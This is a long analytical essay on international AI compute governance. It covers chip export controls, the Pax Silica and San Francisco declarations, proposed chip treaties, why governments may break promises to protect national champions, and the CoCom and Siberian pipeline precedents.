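# When national AI ambitions undermine international compute governance commitments

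## What governments have promised on AI chips and computing power

Compute governance means trying to steer artificial intelligence by controlling, tracking or setting conditions on access to compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. For the most advanced AI, nearly all of that power comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Since then governments have made one another a growing number of promises about who may buy the chips and equipment and who may rent time in the data centres. These promises range from a sentence in a joint statement to draft treaties that provide for inspectors.

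Many of the same governments want an AI or chip industry of their own. They give money, orders or protection to a favoured company, a national champion, and want it to sell as much as it can. Export restrictions reduce the number of customers a champion can sell to, so a government may have to choose between keeping a restriction and helping its champion. Sometimes a restriction serves both aims, and a government may keep it because it also stops a foreign rival from getting the champion's technology.

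### Why chips can be controlled

Chips are easier to govern than algorithms because they are physical objects, whereas nobody can recall an algorithm once it is published. Factories make chips in known numbers, freight companies carry them, and a data centre that holds a hundred thousand of them needs a large building, a cooling plant and a grid connection that anyone with satellite images can find. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2 had four years earlier. (The initials stand for the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) Belfield reckoned that another jump of that size was possible by 2030 and would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about the demand of a city of a million people.

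Very few companies can make such chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that builds extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. It also dominates the market for the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and much of the other equipment.

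Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of governments that coordinate their nuclear exports, keeps a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each item on the list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip chain have only one to three, and the companies are based in five places, all American allies or partners. A few governments acting together can therefore cut off the supply.

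Belfield and co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government can restrict them without restricting the chips in phones and cars. Stockpiling does not help a buyer much, because new generations arrive so quickly that a stockpile goes out of date within a few years. A country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying from the same suppliers.

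This leverage depends on compute remaining important. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Belfield concedes that the case for compute governance would be much weaker if returns to scale failed, or if companies learned to spread training across many small sites.

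The concentration also creates a political problem, because each chokepoint is a company that some government prizes. Five governments are few enough to reach an agreement, but any one of them can make it fail because each holds something the others cannot quickly replace.

### Five kinds of promise

The table orders the commitments by strength, from those backed by legal penalties to those that are only proposals.

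| Commitment | Binds whom | To do what | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| National export-control law with extraterritorial reach, such as the US chip rules | Companies, including foreign ones whose products depend on US technology | Get a licence before selling listed chips, machines, software or know-how | Fines, prison, loss of access to American goods |
| The Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 governments, politically | Control the items on shared lists through their own laws; exchange information | No formal penalty |
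| Informal alignment between allies | The governments that took part in the talks | Write similar controls into national law | Diplomatic pressure, or US rules applied over their heads |
| Political declarations, such as Pax Silica | Signatories, politically | Cooperate and consult | No penalty |
| Proposed treaties | Nobody yet | Register chips, admit inspectors, refuse chips to outsiders | On paper, loss of chip supply |

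This section starts with national law because courts and customs officers enforce it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. The foreign direct product rule extends its authority beyond American borders. For example, a plant in Taiwan might make an AI chip for a designer in a third country, with neither company being American. If the plant used American machines or the designer used American software, as nearly all do, BIS can still require an American licence before the chip goes to a restricted buyer. A foreign company that ignores this requirement risks losing access to tools it cannot work without.

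A law of this kind is an odd promise, because it binds companies but the government that wrote it can loosen it whenever it likes. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers of chip access, but the next administration dropped it that May. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, describes the Trump administration's use of chip controls as "somewhat erratic" and notes that it has lately applied controls to AI models as well. Allies that match American rules have no assurance that those rules will still be in force the next year.

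The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, is the main standing body through which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, including chips. Participation is voluntary. Members agree on lists of controlled goods, write them into national law, and tell one another about certain sales and refusals. Each member makes its own licensing decisions and cannot veto another's. Changes to the lists require consensus and Russia is a member, which partly explains why controls on AI chips and lithography machines developed largely outside Wassenaar.

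The governments that matter most for chips have negotiated privately. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan each tightened their controls on chip-making machines after reaching an unpublished understanding with the United States. This informal alignment has less formal standing than the Wassenaar Arrangement but has probably had more effect on AI chips, because it led to new licensing rules in the countries that make the machines. However, outsiders cannot check what each government promised, and the governments can later disagree about the terms. Some members of the US Congress consider the approach too weak, and the MATCH Act is an attempt to make allies match American controls by law.

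*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and for a possible international oversight body. The statement concerned models more than chips, and governments that call for a rule have not yet bound themselves to adopt it.

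As of December 2026, no government has signed a binding multilateral treaty on compute, although the United States and China discuss AI limits with each other and several groups of researchers have drafted treaties. Most of the evidence on whether governments keep promises about compute therefore concerns export controls.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the most ambitious of the political declarations. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. In the founding text, reprinted in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories affirm a shared commitment "to advance mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security for our peoples". They also cite President Trump's call for economic alliances built on "trusted technology". According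 to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*, the text covers the whole chain from AI models and chips to minerals, energy, data centres and freight. The signatories promise to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, coordinate on investment security, and counter dumping and overcapacity. They do not name China, but it is the obvious target.

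*Pax Silica Can It Stop China*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Australia among Pax Silica's founding signatories. India, Qatar, Finland and Sweden had joined by June 2026, when Helberg convened a summit in Washington. Germany and the Netherlands joined at the summit. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records its signature on behalf of the EU. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama joined the same week, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement but is not a formal signatory.

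The governments that signed Pax Silica took on no legal duty. Startmag describes it as a declaration of intent. The European Commission confirmed that it is a non-binding political statement, according to a Euronews report that Tao (2026) cites in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. CEPA's critics found its membership criteria unclear and its commitments to action vague.

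Many governments signed Pax Silica largely for access to chips, and partly for money. Startmag, citing Euractiv, reports that EU governments approved the signature only after American reassurances, and that eastern members in particular had asked for guarantees on deliveries of AI chips. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published by Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows federal spending, could not establish that Congress had appropriated any of the money or that the department had spent any. Such inducements are called side payments, meaning money, market access or technology that a government receives in return for compliance. In Pax Silica, the compliance is harder to identify than the inducements.

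*Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid, argues that Washington concentrates its chip diplomacy on the newest generation and leaves world markets open for older chips. It argues that sales of those older chips help Nvidia pay for its next design, which keeps China about 18 months behind. If that is right, the United States, which leads the coalition, has drawn the restrictions partly to suit its own national champion, the company they restrict. *Pax Silica* adds that the arrangement creates a hierarchy inside the American-led system, which is not how Helberg presents it to partners.

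### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, at a Pax Silica retreat, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The fullest account of its wording is the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), an agency report based on the State Department's release.

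The signatories agreed on what needs protecting. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, components, knowledge and manufacturing capability whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of AI in key industries, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbours" and security hubs, and technology security. They also called for stronger enforcement of the national policies that protect sensitive technologies. Enforcement matters most for compute governance, because agreed controls have no effect without it, but each government still enforces its own policies as it sees fit.

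The signatories adopted no common list of controlled technologies and set up no binding joint restriction on exports to China, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026), in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*. The text imposes no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, as Radar Digital noted in *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), and any specific measure will depend on later decisions.

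The closest thing to an enforcement mechanism is a separate American project called the Silicon Highway. The State Department wants a contractor to build a system, starting in Panama, that would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to score their risk, and speed trusted cargo through customs. The system could make it harder to divert legally exported goods to buyers who are not allowed to have them. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public grant listing showed estimated total funding of $0. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the contract.

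Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed that day. The week before, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported their worries about vague definitions, the American fondness for the word "superintelligence", and their freedom to regulate. 凤凰网 relayed a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission expected to sign within days. The text concerned protecting chip technology, but the home governments of ASML and TSMC were not among that day's signatories.

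### The French objection

Months earlier, French officials had made a broader complaint, calling Pax Silica an attempt to colonise Europe and a contradiction of the EU's own policy, as The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* recounts. Their case was stronger because the Commission had unveiled a technological sovereignty programme a fortnight before the EU decided to join. The programme aimed to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, including American ones, whereas coordinating chip supply and export policy with Washington ties a government more closely to the supplier it depends on most. Critics feared that Europe would end up bound to American technologies and export rules in exchange for membership of a group the Americans had set up. The French government disputed reports that it alone had held up the Commission's mandate, but it did not hide its discomfort.

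The Commission answered that signing would contribute to sovereignty, since Europe does not make enough advanced chips to act alone and can shape the rules better from inside. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), however, an EU official says that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help set the standards so that they are not imposed on anyone.

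The French are right about who leads the coalition, but less convincing about what refusing to sign would achieve. American extraterritorial rules already apply to European companies that use American technology, whether or not their governments have signed anything, and signing a non-binding text adds little to that exposure. The main risk for Europe is the rules that the working groups might later produce.

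### Two treaties on paper

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that have not accepted International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. A new International AI Agency would set and monitor safety and security standards for frontier AI. Member governments would regulate their own AI developers to those standards and track their chips. They would likewise refuse large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

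Belfield would introduce the controls in stages. Each chip would first receive a unique ID and an entry in a registry that tracks it from manufacture to disposal. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start with. Suppliers would then record every transfer, and auditors would check at random for diversion. Later chips would carry hardware that can verify their location or limit how many of them work together. Members would withhold chips from governments outside the agency only in the final stage.

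Inspection would also start lightly. The agency would check whether companies had published what they promised, and could monitor chips remotely with cryptographic methods that do not reveal what a chip is computing. Visits to data centres would come last and cover only the largest sites. They might be limited to randomly chosen racks to protect companies' trade secrets. Belfield does not expect this soon, since the nuclear agency took thirteen years to arrive at its model inspection agreement.

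Under the proposal, a government that stayed out could not build up a large stock of new AI chips until it complied. For China that would be milder than the 2024 controls, which offered no way to regain access. Belfield expects the governments that host the supply chain to join because they worry about China, value the American alliance, and would not want a lightly supervised "compute haven" to undercut them. Belfield admits that the proposal has costs. Exclusion encourages smuggling and gives outsiders a reason to build their own chips. It would also divide the world into haves and have-nots, much as the nuclear treaty did, and large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. Belfield also assumed that bipartisan support in Washington would keep the chip controls in place for the foreseeable future, which the erratic record since then makes harder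 to accept.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a more drastic measure, a Global Compute Pause Button that would temporarily halt the training of AI models above a set amount of compute worldwide. They measure compute in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that a training run performs, and cite 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a ceiling that regulators have discussed. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a pause at that threshold would forbid repeating a training run that OpenAI completed in 2022. A panel of experts would revise the threshold as algorithms improve.

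The obligations would cover every stage of a chip's life. Governments would set production quotas and license exports. Sellers would verify their customers' identities and report to a global registry. Manufacturers would build limits into the hardware, such as a cap on the number of operations or a licence that the chip must renew to keep running. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to taxation, in which legislators write the tax code, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for cheats afterwards. For compute, the auditors would examine supply chains and usage logs, and the authorities would seize illicit chips and fine data centres.

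Under this design, quotas and export licences would apply to chip manufacturers, so a government that stayed out could buy only the chips that members let through, with the limits already built in. This works as long as no non-member can make comparable chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and that some of the hardware is not ready.

Either treaty would eventually send auditors into data centres that belong to the companies governments most want to protect. Belfield draws a parallel with the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no verification system. In the 1990s negotiators worked on a protocol to add one. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it for fear of losing trade secrets, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft.

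## Why a government might break its promise to protect a national champion

The American drug companies that opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention had to lobby their government from outside. By contrast, what political scientists call a developmental state directs credit, protection and licences to chosen industries and demands performance, often exports, in return. Officials who have arranged a company's loans and set its sales targets hardly need a lobbyist to tell them how losing a market would hurt the company.

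### Support, and what the state wants for it

The theory grew out of Chalmers Johnson's *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a study of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry that compared Japan with the United States. Japanese governments decided which industries the country ought to have and worked to create them, while American governments wrote rules for competition and left the choice of industries to the market. American governments mostly used trade policy to strengthen political ties, but Japan put industry first. An American president could therefore give up some exports for a diplomatic purpose without damaging a government plan, whereas a Japanese minister who did so would be undoing the ministry's work.

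MITI rarely gave companies direct orders, but those that followed its signals got easy access to capital, tax breaks, and approval to import foreign technology or set up joint ventures. Until 1964 MITI also decided who received foreign currency, so any company that needed to buy abroad depended on the ministry. Sony and Honda succeeded without strong government ties, but Johnson found few other such cases.

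Corporate debt gave the government a stake in how companies fared. In 1972 Japanese companies owned only about 16 per cent of their capital, compared with 52 per cent in the United States. Large firms borrowed the rest from banks that depended on the Bank of Japan, which Johnson describes as in practice an arm of the Ministry of Finance. In a later chapter, *Political Institutions and Economic Performance*, Johnson reports that South Korean companies financed around 80 per cent of their assets with loans. Korean businessmen knew they could lose their credit and face tax inspections if they fell out with the government.

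The economist Alice Amsden spent almost ten years studying more than thirty big South Korean businesses and a number of small Taiwanese toolmakers. Her essay for The American Prospect, *East Asia's Challenge* (1990), describes how large the favours to Korean firms were. For over 25 years, the most favoured firms paid negative real interest on foreign loans, meaning that inflation was higher than their interest rate, while borrowers on the unofficial market paid 15 to 20 per cent.

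Korea, Japan and Taiwan attached performance standards to their industrial subsidies, while governments in Latin America and Eastern Europe mostly did not. In Korea, officials and companies negotiated export targets in almost every industry, and the government generally punished firms that performed poorly. Amsden valued export targets partly because they are unambiguous.

An export ban hurts a government that has backed a national champion more than the lost sales alone would suggest. The company has less income to repay its state-backed loans. Government officials also can no longer easily tell whether its sales are low because it is failing or because they have forbidden it to sell. They must either excuse it from its sales target or penalise it for obeying the law.

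Johnson also saw that a developmental state is slow to deal with harms outside its main goal. The Japanese government kept pursuing fast growth long after serious pollution had become common knowledge. Once it made pollution a priority in the 1970s, it handled the problem more effectively than the American government did. Export controls deal with a comparable harm, the danger that a hostile army will use what the champion sells. If the analogy holds, a developmental state can be expected to join a coalition late and reluctantly, then police its companies well if it comes to see the threat as its own.

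Whether a government can police its national champion depends partly on what the sociologist Peter Evans called embedded autonomy, the combination of a coherent bureaucracy with close links to society. Evans put South Korea at the successful end, Zaire under its predatory government at the other, and Brazil and India in between. Export control officials who talk to a company every week know what it makes and who buys it, but they also hear its complaints. If they aren't independent enough to refuse the company, they will do a poor job of licensing its exports.

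These theories describe countries that were catching up decades ago, and Johnson's example of the opposite type was the United States, which leads today's chip controls. That contrast has since faded. In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) argues that both the United States and China now practise "AI mercantilism", combining export controls with industrial policies to build capacity at home and hold rivals back. A coalition leader with its own industrial programme therefore also has reasons to bend the rules.

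### When the state owns the company

Japan's government ran businesses itself for about fifteen years after 1868, then turned to private firms because state operation had brought corruption, bureaucracy and ineffective monopolies. Taiwan relied on state ownership for much longer. Amsden found that large state enterprises there did the job that private conglomerates did in Korea. In 1976 public enterprises still produced 22 per cent of GDP in Taiwan, compared with 9 per cent in Korea, and they received most of the loans.

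A government has more reason to break its promise when it owns the champion. Foreign sales by a private company bring the state taxes and jobs, but sales by a state-owned one also bring it the profit and often a diplomatic relationship with the buyer. Politicians may also use a state-owned company to hand out jobs and contracts, which gives them personal reasons to protect it.

A government has trouble punishing a company it owns. A fine moves money from one part of the government to another, and an official who investigates the company may report to the minister who appointed its chairman. Foreign governments can still sanction the company, but that amounts to sanctioning the state, and a coalition leader may hesitate to do that to an ally.

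A government can order a company it owns to stop selling to a customer, and can replace the chairman if the company does not comply. To make a private firm stop, it usually needs a law, a licensing decision and perhaps a court case, and the shareholders may demand compensation. Continued sales by a state-owned enterprise are therefore better evidence of what its government wants than sales by a private company would be. They are not proof, because managers can hide sales from the government, and a weak ministry may control a powerful state company only on paper.

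### A simple inequality

These pressures fit into a rough formula for a single government. It keeps its commitment when

S + B + P > w × L

- S stands for the side payments that the government gets only if it complies.
- B is the security benefit that depends on its own compliance. If the target can buy the same goods elsewhere, B is close to zero. If the government hosts the only supplier, B can be large.
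- P is the expected penalty: the chance that others detect a breach and punish it, multiplied by what the punishment would cost.
- L is the income that the champion loses by not selling, minus anything it gains from the restriction, such as protection against a buyer who would have copied its product.
- w is the champion's political weight. At a weight of 1 the government counts a dollar lost by the champion like any other dollar. A developmental state that has arranged the company's loans and built an export plan around it will use a higher number.

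In an example with invented numbers, a country's champion makes chip-making machines and could earn $2 billion a year from sales to the forbidden country. The government gives the champion's earnings a political weight of 1.5, so it values those sales at $3 billion. Against this, the coalition leader offers side payments worth $1 billion a year, and the government values the security it gains from its own restraint at $1.5 billion. It also sees a one-in-five chance that the leader would catch a breach and impose costs of $5 billion, an expected penalty of $1 billion. Together, these reasons to comply are worth $3.5 billion, which is more than the $3 billion from the sales, so the government keeps its promise.

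Now the leader lets its own companies sell similar machines to the same country. The champion, the side payments and the penalty stay the same. But the target can get most of what it wants whatever this government does, so the security benefit of holding back falls to $0.5 billion. The left-hand side drops to $2.5 billion, and the government has reason to break its promise. To restore compliance, the leader could raise its side payments from $1 billion to more than $1.5 billion. It could also inspect more carefully. If the chance of detection rose from one in five to one in two, the expected penalty would be $2.5 billion and the government would comply again, without any increase in the punishment.

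No cabinet actually calculates this sum. A defence ministry and a trade ministry in the same government would estimate the terms differently, and the stronger ministry usually decides. Political weight is the hardest of the five terms to measure, because outsiders can mostly infer it only from what the government does. That makes it easy to explain any breach afterwards by claiming that the champion must have been very important. The formula is useful only if the evidence for each term is independent of the breach.

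### Exporters who comply because they export

In the inequality, a large exporter gives a government a reason to cheat, but work on nuclear weapons suggests that exporters can have the opposite effect. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (Solingen, 1994) examines why some "fence-sitters", countries that had kept open the option of building a bomb, gave up that option.

External threats explain too little about why governments pursue or renounce nuclear weapons. Those threats stayed much the same for thirty years while several governments changed course. South Korea and Taiwan renounced the bomb despite dangerous neighbours, and Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa did so without any great power's protection. Democracy does not explain these decisions well either. Military rulers in Brazil and Argentina began nuclear cooperation in 1980, while elected governments in India and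 Pakistan failed to agree to disarm.

Solingen looked instead at who held power at home. Governments that relied on the support of exporters, banks and internationally minded professionals were more likely to accept nuclear restraint, because since the 1970s countries that were ambiguous about the bomb had lost access to foreign markets, capital and technology. Restraint could bring debt relief, investment and export markets. It also let reformers cut expensive state nuclear programmes that their opponents depended on. Those opponents included firms competing with imports, state employees, and politicians who feared losing state enterprises as a source of patronage.

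The same logic should apply to chips. A champion that needs foreign machines, software and customers has a lot to lose if its government becomes known for breaking controls, so compliance should be better where the industry is more internationally connected. Weymouth describes a similar exchange in present-day blocs, where governments contribute important inputs and lower their barriers, and get markets and advanced technology in return. Even the most powerful states need partners, since no country has all the computing power, talent, energy and capital.

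The comparison is weaker in one important respect, because chip controls require the exporters themselves to turn customers away. Exporters in Argentina or Brazil gave up nothing when the government closed a bomb programme, and some were glad to see it go. A company that buys its tools from the United States and sells much of its output in China has reasons to want its government both to comply and to cheat, and Solingen's theory covers only the reason to comply.

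The two hypotheses can still make different predictions. If Solingen's logic carries over, a government that depends on the leader's technology should keep its promise even when its champion is large and favoured. If the developmental-state account is the better guide, the governments that break their promises should be those with the most heavily supported champions. In the inequality, dependence on the leader raises both P, because the leader can cut the champion off, and S, because continued access is itself a benefit. The outcome therefore depends on how much the champion needs from the leader compared with how much it earns from the target.

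### What a good record proves

Even if most governments keep their promises, national champions may still be a threat. In the early 1990s, some scholars of international law took a reassuring view of treaties in general. They found that governments mostly comply with little enforcement, and attributed the failures to vague wording, weak administration and events outside anyone's control. They recommended help and consultation over punishment.

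Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that governments usually comply with their agreements but disputed that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They describe a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district make as few mistakes as those in a neighbouring district, despite having 75 per cent fewer rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what they sign, and seldom negotiate agreements that they expect to break.

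The important factor is therefore the depth of an agreement, meaning how far governments must depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues modelled two governments that would each charge 100 per cent tariffs without a treaty. To support a 5 per cent cut, each needs to threaten only two periods of punishment. Even threatening permanent punishment supports a cut of no more than about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cut gets deeper. The punishment must ensure that the cheating government loses at least as much as it gained, which can require more than retaliation in kind.

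Downs and colleagues admit that their historical evidence is mixed. Treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts in missiles and armies with no provision for enforcement, though they doubt that the Soviet collapse left much to enforce. Japan broke the naval limits that the great powers agreed in Washington after the First World War. Its cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20 per cent bigger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding well to those it knew about. In trade, governments broke agreed rules to please protected industries, as the United States did with sugar quotas and Japan with limits on imported beef and citrus.

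Perfect compliance with Pax Silica would prove almost nothing about cooperation on chips, because its signatories can comply by attending meetings. A licensing rule that stops a national champion from selling its best product to its biggest customer is a much harder test. Even if a government breaks such a rule once, the rule may still produce more cooperation than a dozen declarations that nobody has broken.

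### How coalitions break

A member government can refuse openly, by declining to adopt a control or by repealing it. This takes some confidence, because everyone can see the refusal and the leader knows at once whom to punish.

A member can also break its promise less visibly, by passing the law and then not enforcing it. The licensing office may have only a handful of staff, for example, and nobody visits the customer. Outsiders often cannot tell whether such a government is unwilling or unable to enforce the law. Offering it inspectors and software can help show which. If enforcement improves with that help, the government probably lacked capacity, but if it improves only under threat, the government was probably protecting someone.

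The leader can also damage the agreement by exempting its own firms from a rule that it presses on others. This self-exemption reversed the outcome in the invented example, and it can affect every member at once.

In substitution, the target or a member of the coalition builds a replacement for the controlled product. No government has to break its promise for this to happen. Governments may keep refusing licences as agreed, but the refusals protect less and less, and the champion loses a customer that may never come back. The other kinds of break can slow substitution by letting the target buy finished products, or speed it up by letting the target buy the means to make its own.

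### Five questions for any promise

Each of these asks for something that outsiders can at least partly check before a government has broken or kept its word.

1. What does the champion stand to lose? The share of its sales that go to the target is a start. It matters more if those sales pay for the next generation of products, and less if the company has other buyers waiting.

2. Does one body both promote the champion and police it? MITI licensed Japan's exports as well as encouraging them. A body that answers for sales figures has a reason to approve doubtful orders, although it may also know the industry better than anyone else in government.

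3. How far does the champion depend on the leader's technology? If it would have to stop production without American software or parts, the leader can punish it quickly. If it could replace them within a year or two, the threat is weaker, and using it may drive the company to find other suppliers.

4. Does the leader keep the same rule? Members watch what the leader's own companies may sell to the target, and how long each restriction lasts before Washington, in most of these cases, changes it.

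5. Can anyone see a breach? A chip-making machine fills a room and needs regular servicing by specialists. A crate of chips can pass through several trading companies in a week, and a customer who rents computing time over the internet may never take delivery of anything.

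## CoCom: the Siberian pipeline and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sales

The closest precedent for today's chip controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its Western European allies founded it in 1949 to keep arms and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan joined in 1952, and the members dissolved the committee in 1994. *Finding Common Ground* (National Academies, 1991) describes it as an informal forum associated with NATO. Members agreed on lists of nuclear goods, munitions and dual-use industrial goods, and each government wrote the lists into its own law and ran its own licensing. Changing a list or making an exception to sell any of the more sensitive goods required unanimity. Members therefore had a veto that CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, does not give them.

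CoCom could do little about a breach. According to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), it had a permanent staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. It had no power to punish members, and each government decided for itself whether a sale needed the committee's review. In 1976 the American manufacturer Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. American officials first refused, then relented because the Soviets could get such presses from France, and took the case to CoCom. France had already sold the Soviets comparable machines without asking the committee and never admitted it, so CoCom rejected the American request, and Cyril Bath lost the sale despite following the procedure. Wrubel adds that until the Toshiba affair the United States overlooked its allies' evasions because it feared that pressing them would break up CoCom.

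Controls also cost the allies more. Trade with the East made up 1.7 per cent of American exports, but between 2 and 6 per cent of the total trade of the larger European countries. Even so, the members agreed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to allow no exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies. In January 1982 they held their first ministerial meeting in 25 years. By then the United States was trying to stop the Siberian pipeline, which the CoCom lists did not cover.

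### The pipeline, 1981 to 1982

In 1981 the Soviet Union ordered equipment in Western Europe for a pipeline of roughly 4,500 kilometres to bring gas from western Siberia. European governments wanted fuel from outside the Middle East and, in a recession, the engineering work, so they helped finance the pipeline. The Heritage Foundation's *Is the Soviet Gas Pipeline a Steel Noose?*, which opposed the project, reports that West Germany's official export insurer guaranteed bank loans and that France lent another $140 million for French equipment.

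The Soviets ordered 125 turbines of a General Electric design to drive the compressors that push gas through the pipeline: 57 from Nuovo Pignone in Italy, 47 from AEG-Kanis in West Germany and 21 from John Brown in Scotland. All three firms built them under American licence and relied on General Electric for the rotors. In France, Creusot-Loire was a main contractor for the compressor stations, and Dresser France, which belonged to a Texan company, made compressors. According to Hansard (1982), the parliamentary record, a trade minister, Peter Rees, told the House of Commons in July 1982 that British firms had won contracts worth more than £200 million, and an MP put John Brown's share at over £100 million.

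The Polish government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. President Reagan blamed Moscow, and on 29 December he barred American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban covered the General Electric rotors, but not goods that European firms could make themselves. In a declassified paper, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions Involving Oil*, Commerce Department specialists argued that the United States would have to extend the controls to block or delay the pipeline.

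For almost six months American officials used the possibility of extending the ban to press the allies to restrict cheap credit to the Soviet Union. A summit at Versailles in early June produced only vague wording on credit. On 18 June Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American licences, including those that had signed their contracts before the ban existed. The extension was an early form of the foreign direct product rule that BIS now applies to chips.

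Britain responded with the Protection of Trading Interests Act, which it had passed two years earlier to resist this kind of claim. On 30 June the government made an order under the Act, and Rees put what he called a "strong objection" to the American commerce secretary, according to Hansard. The order was a legal preliminary and did not release any firm from its contracts, as Rees explained in a written answer in Hansard. On 2 August the government made it illegal for named companies, including John Brown and the British arms of two American oil-equipment groups, to comply with the embargo. In Hansard it justified this by citing Britain's trading interests and the fact that the contracts all predated the embargo.

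The French government went further and ordered Dresser France to deliver, although its American parent had told it to stop. Dresser France held the shipment for three days while diplomats tried to resolve the dispute, and the freighter *Borodine* sailed with the compressors in late August. West Germany had no statute like the British one, but Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's government said publicly that German firms should honour their contracts. The Italian government took the same position, and it also had an interest as an owner because Nuovo Pignone belonged to the state energy group ENI. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of another Texan company, to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union, and rejected the American claim to jurisdiction over it.

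The European Community (1982) filed formal comments on 12 August and called on the United States to withdraw the rules. European officials objected that the Americans had applied them retroactively and with too little consultation. They also disputed the security argument, estimating that Siberian gas at its peak would supply less than 4 per cent of the Community's energy.

The Commerce Department punished the companies with "temporary denial orders", which cut a firm off from American goods and technology. Dresser France and Creusot-Loire received theirs as the *Borodine* sailed, and Nuovo Pignone received one in early September. On 9 September a Soviet freighter left Glasgow with six John Brown turbines, and The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982) reported that American officials expected to announce sanctions within hours. AEG-Kanis had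 also been sanctioned by October. Within about a week of the first orders, however, the department narrowed the penalties to oil and gas equipment so that the companies could continue their other business.

Reagan lifted the embargo on 13 November. The allies had agreed to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, to strengthen CoCom's controls on strategic goods and to work towards a common export credit policy. France announced the same day that it was not a party to the agreement. Margaret Thatcher told the Commons that the United States had withdrawn both the December and the June measures in full, according to Hansard. The terms did not affect the contracts Washington had tried to stop, and gas began to flow to Western Europe through the new line in 1984.

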